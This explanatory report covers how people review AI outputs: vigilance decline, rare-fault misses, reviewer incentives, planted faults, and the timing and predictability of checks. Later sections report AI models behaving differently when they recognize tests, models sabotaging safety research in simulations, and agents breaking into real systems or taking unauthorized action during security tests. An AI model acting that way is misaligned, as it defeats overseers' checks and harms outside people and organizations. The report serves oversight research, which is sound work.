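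On a set of images from 100 categories, FALCON was right 74.0% of the time, averaged over all ways of dividing the work, compared with 71.0% for the next-best method. On three other image sets, the gain was between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points. FALCON also outperformed the other methods when the simulated reviewer declined as the mammogram readers had. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions. They tested the system on simulated people, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with real ones.

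### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even a fresh reviewer misses more faults when faults are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets in a visual search when 10% or fewer of the displays contain one. In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of missed targets quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

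Experts also miss more faults when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than in that session.

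Some of this effect is reasonable, since a flag is less likely to be right when faults are rare. The earlier reviewer, with a sensitivity of 1.7, misses 20% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable outputs. That is the best balance if half the outputs are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad. If only 10% are faulty, the reviewer would make the fewest mistakes by missing 68% of faults and wrongly flagging 1.6% of acceptable outputs.

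With Turan's penalties of 50 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the reviewer should miss only 3% of the faults, even though this means wrongly flagging 57% of the acceptable outputs. A reviewer who responds only to how rare faults are will therefore miss far too many serious ones.

Adding reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those images on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because students were more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, and voting makes the more likely answer win more often. If a single flag were enough to stop an output, two independent reviewers who each missed 51% of faults would together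 miss only 26%, but they would also raise more false alarms. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same faults.

Rarity also affects random audits, because most of the outputs they select are acceptable. In the earlier example, reviewers checked 90 of the 900 outputs that looked safe and found 3 faults, which gave an estimate of 30 faults in all 900. If the reviewers missed 40% of the faults in their sample, the true number would be about 50.

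### Why reliable AI makes careful review expensive

Reviewers who are alert and able to find faults may still decide that looking isn't worth the effort. As a result, the more reliable an AI system is, the more a company has to pay people to check it carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The AI errs with probability *p*. A reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the company cannot observe. In the simplest version, the reviewer corrects an AI error with probability *e*, and the effort costs them e²/2. If they earn *R* for each output that turns out right, they choose

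e = R·p,

since effort changes the result only when the AI was wrong.

To have 80% of the errors corrected, the company must pay 0.8/*p* for each right output, where *p* is the AI's error rate. That is 8 when the error rate is 10%, 80 when it is 1% and 800 when it is 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32. Almost all the money pays the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right without help.

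Suppose the AI errs 1% of the time and each uncorrected error costs the company 100. Correcting 80% of the errors would save 0.8 per output. That saving outweighs the reviewer's effort but is far less than the 80 the company would have to pay, so the company gives up careful review.

More complicated rewards do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on how many outputs are right, it must rise without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Checking only a random sample of the reviewer's work does not change this.

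The proof assumes that pay cannot be negative and that reviewers care only about money and effort. If the company could instead fine the reviewer 80 for each missed error, the reviewer would make the same effort, and the expected fine would be only 0.16 per output. Few people would accept such a contract, but professional pride or the fear of losing a job may have a similar effect.

A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a company might respond: delay adopting the AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The third option makes sense only if the difference in reliability is small. For example, if an AI errs 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects 80% of the errors, 2% of the outputs are still wrong. An unreviewed AI would beat that with a 1% error rate but not with a 5% error rate.

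The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and all its errors fall in a recognizable 5% of its outputs. The error rate among those outputs is 20%, so the company needs to offer only 4 per right output instead of 80, and only for those outputs.

### Complacency and lost skill

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it usually works. Automation bias, a related problem, means following a system's advice even when the advice is wrong. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which AI suggestions reduced inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Copying correct suggestions would have raised the share, so the fall must have come from following wrong ones.

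People can also trust AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment.

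Over a longer period, reviewers may also lose their skill at finding faults. *The Institutional Window* models skill as growing when a person deals with an AI failure and fading when they leave the work to the AI. If skill grows and fades at the same rate, then when the AI fails 10% of the time, a reviewer must work actively on 91% of cases to keep their skill. When it fails 1% of the time, they must work actively on 99%.

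These figures apply if checking a correct output teaches nothing. If it teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the required shares are 65% and 66%, so the AI's reliability hardly affects them. Either way, a person who rarely does the work needs practice.

### Planting known faults

Planting known faults in the review queue, which earlier served to measure the detection rate, can also give reviewers a reason to look for errors. Yin and colleagues propose deliberately making the AI's answer wrong in a small share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In their simplest version, a reviewer's effort equals the share of planted errors times the bonus, however reliable the AI is. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error, a bonus of 16 is enough to get reviewers to correct 80% of all errors, including real ones. The expected bonus is 0.64 per output,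 less than the saving of 0.8 in the example above, so the company would now pay for careful review.

The method works only if reviewers cannot recognize planted errors without checking the output. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these errors by altering correct AI outputs or reusing real AI mistakes that people have corrected. They report needing 70% to 80% less money for equally precise estimates, but they calculated the reviewers' effort from the model rather than observing real people. A company would also have to make sure that no planted error stays in an output it uses.

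*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tested to help people detect rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased detection was adding short periods in which targets were frequent and people were told whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms.

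Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labeling platform. A third of the images were test images with known answers, and people learned the right answer after each one. The other images needed labels, and 20% of them showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the test images also showed one, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share of test images with cancerous cells to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms.

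The test images also let Epping and colleagues correct for people's reluctance afterwards. They asked some participants for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, then used the known answers to adjust each person's judgments and the average of nine people's judgments. For example, if abnormal images tend to get an average of 35%, the correction might raise 35% to 59% and reverse the verdict. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, the corrected averages missed only about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. Adjusting only the individual judgments made the results worse, with about 60% of the cancerous cells missed. The method requires several people to review each output, so most companies could use it only for important outputs.

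A company must plant far more faults to change what reviewers expect than to reward reviewers. The balanced test images in Epping and colleagues' experiment raised the overall share of cancerous cells from 20% to 30%. If 1% of an agent's outputs were faulty, a company would need to plant about 41 faults for every 100 real outputs to reach 30%. Planting ten per 100 would raise the share to only 10%, a rate at which people in laboratory searches still miss many targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening.

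### Breaks, bonuses and easier checks

The timing of the vigilance decrement suggests keeping review sessions under half an hour. How much a break would help depends on why performance falls. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* contrasts two explanations: people use up mental resources, or boredom makes their minds wander. Rest should help if reviewers have used up their mental resources, but more varied work might be better if they are bored.

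If the mammogram readers' decline were steady, they would correctly recall 72% of the relevant cases over 100 readings. A break halfway that fully restored them would raise this to 75%. About 4.5 more readings at the tired rate of 66% would produce the same gain. So when many outputs are waiting, such a break is worthwhile only if it takes less time than four or five readings, though a steeper decline would justify a longer break.

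Paying for detection can also reduce the effect of rarity, as the full title of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* indicates, but the details of the payment matter. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 180 people classified up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, they could accept an AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned a fixed amount for each right answer. A second group earned half that amount, plus a bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves. A third could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

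The bonus on every image lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 63.2%. Many people chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy to 65.3%, and raised accuracy on images that people were better at than the AI from 49.9% to 57.3%. But people in that group worked more slowly, finishing 23.6 images on average, versus 25.4 in the group without a bonus. Multiplying these averages gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without one. A bonus can therefore improve accuracy but reduce the number of outputs that people get right when review time is scarce.

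In the Wharton article, Cachon advises making checking faster and easier. In the simplest version of Yin and colleagues' model, an interface that halved the effort of checking would halve the bonus needed for the same care, from 16 to 8 per planted error.

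## When should checks take place, and should they be predictable?

If an AI system works the same way whether or not anyone checks it, the best times to check are early in a task, when there is little to read, and just before any irreversible step. If its behavior depends on whether it expects a check, the reviewer also has to decide how predictable the checks should be. In economic models, regular checks work best for learning how good the work is, and random checks usually work best for discouraging misconduct.

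These models describe people and companies with something to lose, and an AI system may have nothing to lose. But AI models can often recognize a test and may behave differently during one, which is still a reason to keep some checks unpredictable.

### Spacing the checks in a long task

Suppose an agent writes a report in ten stages for a person who has time for three checks. Luo and Ding (2026) model this situation in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*. The agent doesn't know exactly what the person wants, and the longer it works alone, the further its work drifts from what they want. At each check, the person reads everything written so far and gives feedback, and the agent revises the work.

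Luo and Ding assume that the error in a stage grows with the number of stages since the last check and depends on nothing else. A check reduces the errors in the newly reviewed stages to a fixed share, κ, of their original size. Work done after the last check keeps its full error. They also assume that a later check takes more of the person's time because there is more to read.

In the simplest version, the first stage after a check has an error of 1, the second an error of 2, and so on. The errors in a stretch of *d* stages add up to d(d + 1)/2. Six stages without a check produce a total error of 21, while two stretches of three stages produce 12. Each extra stage in a stretch adds more error than the one before, a property called convexity. If reading took no time, the person should therefore space the checks as evenly as possible, with gaps that differ by at most one stage.

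The best times to check also depend on reading time. Suppose the person checks after stages 5 and 8, leaving a gap of five stages and then a gap of three. Checking after stages 3 and 8 instead would leave the same total error, but the first check would cover three stages instead of five. Swapping the gaps in this way improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes before a shorter one. In the best schedule, the gaps between checks therefore stay the same or grow, which Luo and Ding call the nonuniformity principle.

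The table compares schedules for checking ten stages, assuming that a check removes 80% of the error (κ = 0.2) and that reading one stage counts the same as an error of 0.4.

| Checks after stages | Error left in checked stages | Error in unchecked stages | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 9 | 4.4 | 1 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 3.0 | 3 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 2.0 | 10 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
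| 7, 8, 9 | 6.0 | 1 | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 28 | 2.4 | 31.0 |
| none | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55.0 |

No other schedule of three checks does better than the first one. The principle applies only to gaps that end in a check, so the unchecked stretch at the end can be short or long, though here it is a single stage. If checks removed only 30% of the error and reading a stage cost 1.3, the best schedule would be 1, 3, 6, which leaves the last four stages unchecked. With κ = 0.2 again, if reading a stage cost more than 6.6, the person should make all three checks in the first three stages.

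Luo and Ding suggest placing the last check after the final stage, to review the finished work. In the example, moving that check from stage 9 to stage 10 would raise the total from 11.0 to 11.6, even if the person adjusted the earlier checks. A final review is more worthwhile when the last stage matters more than the others, but this model does not allow for that.

The growing gaps also depend on the assumption that the person rereads everything at each check. Programmers often read only what has changed since their last review. If the person did the same, total reading would depend only on when the last check happens, and the best schedule in the example would be evenly spaced, at stages 3, 6 and 9.

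### What the experiments found

Luo and Ding also tested several schedules, with language models in every role. In the first experiment, an agent wrote overviews of earlier research for 40 machine learning papers, using only each paper's title and abstract. Another model, which had the overview from the published paper, gave feedback in place of a human. In the second experiment, an agent built ten web pages, and the reviewing model had a design document that the agent had not seen. A model acting as judge scored the results from 1 to 10.

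| Checks after stages | Overviews: tokens read | Overviews: quality | Web pages: reading load | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 | 24 | 6.58 |

Tokens are words or parts of words. For the web pages, the reading load is the sum of the stage numbers at which checks took place, so earlier checks add less to it by definition.

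Three checks improved the overviews by about one point, but their timing made almost no difference to quality. The five scores lie within 0.2 points of each other, and their standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.18. Early checks required less than a third as much reading as late ones. Timing mattered more for the web pages. Checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the best results, but checks after stages 2, 5 and 8 scored almost as well, and both scores had a standard error of about 0.2.

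These experiments hardly test the nonuniformity principle, because only the schedule 7, 8, 9 violates it. Even the schedule that Luo and Ding call uniform satisfies it, since its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink. The results suggest that saving all the checks for the end is a bad idea. Real reviewers might benefit less from a check after the first stage, when they have seen too little to know what to correct.

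### Steps that nobody can undo

Many agent tasks differ from Luo and Ding's model, in which every stage is equally important and a later check can still repair earlier work. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new database in nine stages and deletes the old copy in the tenth. Each of the first nine stages has a 2% chance of introducing an error that would make the deletion destroy data. A check finds any existing error 80% of the time, and repeated checks are independent.

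Checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 would leave about 7.4 errors per hundred such tasks by the time the agent deletes the old copy. Most of these come from stages 7 to 9, which nobody has checked. A single check after stage 9 would leave 3.6. Three checks after stages 7, 8 and 9 would leave 0.6, so a schedule that did badly in the earlier example is now the safest.

Late checks can waste work, though. If the agent misunderstood the format of the records in stage 1 and the reviewer finds out in stage 7, the agent may have to redo everything. Checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 are a reasonable compromise, leaving 2.3 errors per hundred tasks. More generally, a reviewer can use an early check to correct the direction of the work, and needs another before each irreversible step, wherever it falls in the schedule.

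### When checks change behavior

So far, we have assumed that the agent makes the same mistakes whether or not it expects a check. But a taxpayer or an employee may behave better because they might be checked. Economists study this with inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

Suppose someone gains 1 from misconduct that goes unnoticed and loses 9 if caught. If an inspector checks a share *x* of the work, and a check finds misconduct with probability *d*, the average gain from misconduct is

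(1 − xd)·1 − xd·9 = 1 − 10xd.

Misconduct stops being worthwhile when *xd*, the chance of being caught, reaches 10%. An inspector who catches all the misconduct in the work they check therefore has to check 10% of the work, and one who catches half has to check 20%. In general, if the gain from undetected misconduct is *G* and the loss from being caught is *L*, the chance of being caught has to reach G/(G + L).

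The inspector can reach a 10% chance of catching misconduct in an output with a few long checks or many short ones. With a detection rate of 0.1 per minute, a ten-minute check finds misconduct 63% of the time, so the inspector has to check 16% of the outputs, which takes 1.6 minutes per output on average. A two-minute check finds it 18% of the time, so the inspector has to check 55% of the outputs, but this takes only 1.1 minutes per output on average. Short checks can lose this advantage if the inspector needs time to understand each output before checking it. With two minutes of reading per check, the averages become 1.9 minutes for long checks and 2.2 for short ones.

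The inspector may also be tempted to stop checking. Suppose each check reduces the inspector's payoff by 1 but always catches misconduct if there is any, preventing a loss of 20. If everyone follows the rules, checks find nothing, so the inspector would do better to skip them. But once the checks stop, misconduct becomes worthwhile again.

In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, misconduct occurs 5% of the time, just often enough to justify a check, and the inspector checks 10% of the work. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 would reduce the share of work checked to 1%, but misconduct would still occur 5% of the time. An inspector who could credibly promise to check slightly more than 10%, whatever the checks found, would deter misconduct completely. The inspector's expected loss per output, including the effort of checking, would then fall from 1 to just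 over 0.1.

### Regular checks for information, random ones for incentives

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask when to inspect a company whose quality changes over time. The company can make high quality more likely through effort that nobody else sees. An inspection reveals its current quality to the public, and the company earns more when its reputation is good. The inspector wants the company to make the effort and may also want to know its quality.

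If information is all that matters, the inspector should check at fixed intervals. Right after an inspection, the inspector knows the company's quality, so another inspection would reveal little. The inspector should wait until the quality may have changed.

Random timing is better for incentives. A company that knows the date of the next inspection has little reason to make an effort just after the last one and a strong reason just before the next. Varas and colleagues call this last-minute effort "window dressing". If the chance of an inspection is the same at every moment, the company's incentive stays constant, and the inspector can make it just strong enough to sustain effort.

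The saving can be large. Let *r* be the rate at which the company discounts future income, *s* the rate at which chance events redetermine its quality, and *k* the cost of effort as a share of what a perfect reputation earns. The company makes the effort only if the next inspection is likely to come soon enough, and the required level of incentive is

q = k(r + s)/s.

With fixed dates, the longest interval that works is ln(1/*q*)/(*r* + *s*). With random dates, the lowest inspection rate that works is (*r* + *s*)·*q*/(1 − *q*). If *r* is 0.1 per year, *s* is 1 per year and *k* is 0.2, then *q* is 0.22. The inspector then has to visit every 1.4 years on fixed dates, but only every 3.2 years on average on random dates.

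When information and incentives both matter, Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. A quiet period follows each inspection. When it ends, the inspector checks some companies immediately, and the rest then face a constant chance of inspection. In the example, if the quiet period lasts half a year, the inspector should visit 21% of companies when it ends and the rest at a rate of 0.31 per year. When inspections are cheap enough, the inspector should make only regular visits, because visits frequent enough to supply good information also provide enough incentive.

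"Random" here describes the timing of the check. To estimate a fault rate, a reviewer needs to choose outputs at random, but could do so every Monday. For AI outputs, the time since the last check may also be a poor guide to whether the reviewer's information is out of date. A company's quality can decline gradually, whereas a fixed version of an AI model changes only when someone updates it, its instructions or its tools. A reviewer who wants information should therefore check soon after such a change, or when users start giving the model a new kind of task.

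### Seeking a breakthrough or preventing a breakdown

Whether random or predictable checks give better incentives can depend on the agent's task. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, describe a related result that predictable inspections are best when the agent has to achieve a breakthrough, and random ones when it has to avoid a breakdown. This is because the agent's effort affects how long the project lasts, and therefore whether a planned check still takes place.

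Suppose an inspector can tell whether an agent has been idle at any time since the last check. The agent is looking for a solution and has a 50% chance of finding it on each day of work, which ends the project. If the inspector plans a check after two days, there is only a 25% chance that a working agent will still be looking and have to be checked, while an idle agent will certainly be caught. If the inspector instead tosses a coin to decide whether to check after one day or after three, the chance of having to check a working agent rises to 31%, and an idle agent is no more likely to be caught than with the fixed date.

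If the agent's job is to keep a system running, the calculation is reversed. Suppose a careless agent has a 50% chance each day of causing a breakdown that ends the project, while a careful agent causes none. A check after two days catches a careless agent only 25% of the time, because the system usually breaks down first. Tossing a coin to decide whether to check after one day or three raises this to 31%, and a careful agent is still checked equally often on average. But if no check comes on the first day, the agent knows that none will come until the third, which weakens the threat. A constant chance of a check avoids this problem.

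By this logic, a supervisor should schedule checks on fixed dates for someone searching for the cause of a software bug, and make surprise visits to someone guarding a server.

### Looking for rare but serious signs

An inspector can also choose what to look for. In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), an employer can choose any kind of evidence about a worker's effort, but more informative evidence costs more. The worker earns a fixed wage and can lose the job. Wong proves that the employer should look for rare signs of poor effort and dismiss the worker as soon as one appears, instead of keeping a running score from many weak signs.

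Such a sign need not be conclusive. Suppose it appears *f* times a year when the worker makes an effort, and *R* times as often otherwise. The threat of dismissal is strong enough if

f·(R − 1)·(value of keeping the job) = yearly cost of the effort.

If keeping the job is worth 10 to the worker and avoiding the effort is worth 1 a year, a sign that is twice as likely without effort has to appear 0.1 times a year, while one that is 11 times as likely has to appear only 0.01 times a year. Every dismissal is a false alarm, because the worker in this model always makes the effort. More precise evidence is harder to gather, but it leads to fewer unjust dismissals.

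The longer a worker goes without a bad sign, the more valuable the job becomes to them. The employer should then look for more precise signs that appear less often. The chance of dismissal falls so quickly that some workers are never dismissed.

*Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* considers an employer who can pay to watch a worker and so guarantee effort. It finds that the best times to watch depend on when accidents or other adverse events have occurred.

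### Will the inspector keep checking?

Varas and colleagues, like Wong, assume that the inspector can commit to a plan. Achim and Knoepfle study an inspector who can't. In their model, a company reports whether it complies with a rule, and the inspector can verify the report at a cost. If the incentives work, the company complies as well as it can and always tells the truth. The inspector then knows the result of every inspection in advance and has no immediate reason to inspect.

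Predictable inspections solve this problem. If the inspector fails to appear on the expected date, the company notices and stops making an effort, so the inspector has a reason to keep coming. If inspections are random, the company cannot tell whether the inspector has skipped one or just hasn't selected it. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector who cannot commit gains nothing from randomness, although random inspections strictly lower costs for one who can.

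They suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. One body can plan the inspections and another carry them out, as in German banking supervision, so the planner saves no work by skipping one. Alternatively, an inspector who oversees many companies can inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results, so everyone can see whether the inspections continue.

A team that reviews AI outputs faces the same temptation, even if the AI does not change its behavior in response to checks. Random audits of a reliable AI nearly always find no problems, so a reviewer with a long queue may postpone them indefinitely. The team could have a program select the outputs at random and record whether someone reviewed each one. A manager could then see which audits were missed without relying on the reviewer's account.

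Achim and Knoepfle also find that self-reporting saves inspections, because the inspector doesn't need to visit when a company has already admitted a violation. To encourage early reports, the fine should be lower the sooner the company admits the violation. An AI agent could similarly flag work it is unsure about, but reviewers would still need to check some of the work it did not flag.

The best schedule also depends on how long good behavior lasts. Predictable inspections work in this model because effort today makes compliance at the next inspection more likely. As this link weakens, the cost of predictable inspections grows without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. Separate AI outputs may be an extreme case of a weak link, since giving one careful answer does not prevent a careless one later.

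### What could serve as a penalty for an AI system?

An AI system earns no wage, pays no fines and usually has no career to protect. Often the only immediate consequence of a bad output is that the reviewer rejects it. In the inspection game, *L*, the loss from being caught, is then zero, so misconduct never leaves the system worse off than honest work, and only certain detection eliminates the expected gain.

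Training is a closer equivalent to a penalty. Developers who train the model on reviewers' verdicts can give a reward of −9 for misconduct that reviewers catch and 1 for misconduct that goes unnoticed and is mistaken for good work. If honest work earned 0, training would tend to favor it once reviewers caught more than 10% of the misconduct, as in the game. This would work even if the model had no information about the penalty, because training changes its behavior directly.

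Developers can also make the penalty as large as they like. Varas and colleagues note that with unlimited fines, very rare inspections are enough to deter misconduct. But training requires examples of misconduct, and rare inspections find few. If one output in 1,000 contains misconduct and reviewers check one output in 1,000, they will find about one case per million outputs, however severe the penalty. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful, because a false alarm teaches the model to avoid something acceptable.

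Developers could also withdraw a model's permissions or replace it. This would limit the damage it could do, but would deter misconduct only if the model acted to keep its permissions or avoid replacement. Wong's advice to look for rarer and more precise signs as time passes depends on the worker having increasingly more to lose, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of an AI model. A long clean record may justify checking a model less, but only because it is evidence of reliability.

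The incentive models fit the companies behind AI systems much better. A company that sells an agent has income and a reputation, and it can make efforts to improve quality that its customers do not see. To encourage that effort, a customer could test the agent at unannounced times and publish the results, much like the inspector in the model by Varas and colleagues.

### Do AI models behave differently when they expect a test?

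Even without a penalty, a model may behave differently in situations that look like tests, perhaps because it learned to do so during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that language models can tell evaluations from ordinary use. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Researchers have also altered models' internal activity to make them behave more as they would in ordinary use, which suggests that recognizing a test can affect behavior.

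Models cannot always tell when they are being checked. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. The models could not reliably distinguish these simulations from real use, so how well a model recognizes a check depends partly on how realistic the check is.

A model that believes it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Anthropic investigated four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believes nothing around it is real may take less care, whereas inspection games assume that people behave better when they expect a check. It is still unclear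 how much such beliefs matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026), on another security test, describes agents that took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute was uncertain how far the agents believed that the situation was fictional.

An organization can test whether its own agents behave differently when they are watched. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) offers a possible design. Some agents are told that researchers are monitoring them, and others that nobody is. Another group is told that researchers are the audience but are not monitoring, which helps separate the effect of being watched from the effect of writing for a particular reader.

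If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a check, recognizable checks give misleading results. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of outputs when it recognizes a check and in 2% otherwise. A thousand recognizable checks would find about one case of misconduct, while a thousand unrecognizable ones would find about 20. The simplest way to make checks unrecognizable is to draw the outputs for review only after the model finishes its ordinary work. Nothing in the task can then reveal which outputs a person will read, although the model may still know that some reviews take place.

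Irreversible actions need a check before the agent proceeds, because sampling outputs for review afterwards is too late to stop them. An agent that has to wait for approval may well recognize that it is being checked. This matters less if a person reviews every irreversible action, because the agent then has no unchecked ones on which to behave differently.

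## Do people look for the evidence that the models recommend?

People often don't look for the evidence that the models recommend. In experiments where people choose which of two sources to consult, about as many follow a misleading rule of thumb as choose well. Programmers who review an AI agent's code nearly always do some checking, but many of their checks could not have exposed the fault. Warnings about which outputs deserve suspicion improve people's decisions, but no experiment appears to have shown how to get reviewers to choose better checks.

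### Choosing between two biased advisors

The closest laboratory test comes from *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018). In the experiment, 344 people guessed the color of a ball that a computer had drawn from an urn of 20 green and orange balls. They knew how many balls of each color the urn held, and they could earn $10 for a right guess. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerized advisors to report on the ball, knowing how often each advisor would give each report.

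The better advisor is easier to identify if the balls are AI outputs and the advisors are automatic scanners. A lenient scanner passes every acceptable output but also 30% of the faulty ones, while a strict scanner flags every faulty output but also 30% of the acceptable ones. If 75% of outputs are acceptable, a reviewer who follows the lenient scanner is right 92.5% of the time. One who follows the strict scanner is right 77.5% of the time, barely more than the 75% from accepting everything. The lenient scanner is more accurate because it errs only on faulty outputs, which are less common.

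In this example, the reviewer chooses the scanner that leans toward their own belief. This is a search for disconfirming evidence, because the lenient scanner's only conclusive result is a flag. Che and Mierendorff describe the same pattern with biased news sources.

In half of the main problems, the advisors could give false reports like these. In the other half, they never gave a false report but sometimes gave none. Suppose one scanner conclusively identifies 70% of faulty outputs and 30% of acceptable ones, another conclusively identifies 30% of faulty outputs and 70% of acceptable ones, and both give no result for the rest. A reviewer who expects an acceptable output should use the first scanner, which is better at exposing faults, and will then be right 92.5% of the time instead of 82.5%. Economists would call this scanner biased toward rejection, because it identifies a larger share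 of faulty outputs than of acceptable ones.

The best source therefore leans toward the reviewer's belief when sources give false reports, and against it when they leave out information. In both cases, the best source is the one more likely to prove the reviewer wrong.

People chose the better advisor in 64% of the problems with false reports and 52% of those with missing reports, while choosing at random would have given 50%. In control problems, where one advisor was better whatever the person believed, people chose the better one 89% of the time, so most of them understood the task. Charness and colleagues estimated that 81% of people followed one of four rules. The table shows the kind of evidence each rule leads to.

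| Rule, as the experimenters named it | Evidence sought when reports can be false | Evidence sought when reports can be missing | Share of those following a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimal | disconfirming | disconfirming | 37% |
| confirmation-seeking | disconfirming | confirming | 34% |
| contradiction-seeking | confirming | disconfirming | 17% |
| certainty-seeking | confirming | confirming | 12% |

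The people in the second row always chose the advisor that leaned toward their own belief, which was the best choice in half of the problems and a poor one in the rest. Only the smallest group consistently looked for confirming evidence in this report's sense. The experiment therefore shows that most people have trouble working out which source is most likely to provide evidence against their beliefs, not that they avoid such evidence.

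Charness and colleagues also attribute the mistakes to faulty reasoning. Nobody has a reason to hope that a ball is green, so wishful thinking cannot explain the mistakes. Many people defended their rule with thoughtful but wrong arguments about probability, and those who did badly on a reasoning test were more likely to use a wrong rule. The published version, *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (2021), gives the same explanation.

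People who chose the better advisor improved on guessing from the urn alone by about seven times as much as people who chose the worse one. In half of the sessions, the experimenters later assigned the advisors, and people of every type guessed better with the better one. The estimates suggest that confirmation-seekers would have achieved 77% of the possible improvement in accuracy, instead of 41%, with the best advisor in every problem.

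A company might therefore do better to tell reviewers what to look for, such as an input on which a function fails, than to let them decide what kind of evidence they need. The experiment only partly supports this, because its participants just had to read a report, while a reviewer has to search for the evidence.

### When one source is more reliable than the other

People also tend to choose the source that errs less often, even when the other source would be more useful. In another experiment, 201 people in the United States guessed the color of a ball after consulting one of two experts, each biased toward a different color. When both experts were equally reliable, people chose the right one 66% to 70% of the time. When the expert who leaned against their belief was more reliable, they chose that expert 76% of the time, whether the more likely color had a probability of 60% or 80%. That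 expert was the right choice only at 60%.

Which scanner is more useful depends on how many outputs the reviewer believes are acceptable. Suppose the lenient scanner now passes 70% of faulty outputs, while the strict one still wrongly flags 30% of acceptable ones. If 60% of outputs are acceptable, following the strict scanner gives the right decision 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the lenient one. If 80% are acceptable, an output flagged by the strict scanner has only a 45% chance of being faulty. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the reviewer should then accept even flagged outputs, so the strict scanner doesn't improve on the 80% they would get right by accepting everything. Following the lenient scanner raises this to 86%.

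The preference for the more reliable source may do less harm when people review AI outputs, because a miss is often much worse than a false alarm there. If a miss is at least twice as bad, the strict scanner is also the better choice at 80%.

Participants also sometimes failed to act on conclusive evidence. When the expert biased toward the color they expected reported the other color, the report had to be true, but at least one time in seven they still guessed the color they had expected. In the models of search, the decision-maker always follows such evidence.

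### The part of the model that nobody has tested

Both experiments gave people a single free look, so the results test only the simplest part of the theory. No published laboratory experiment appears to test the dynamic model, in which each moment of searching reduces people's payoff, and they can change what they look for and decide when to stop.

An experimenter could base such a test on the earlier worked case and check whether people who start out 80% sure that an output is correct look for proof, and whether they look for faults instead when the price of a minute of review triples.

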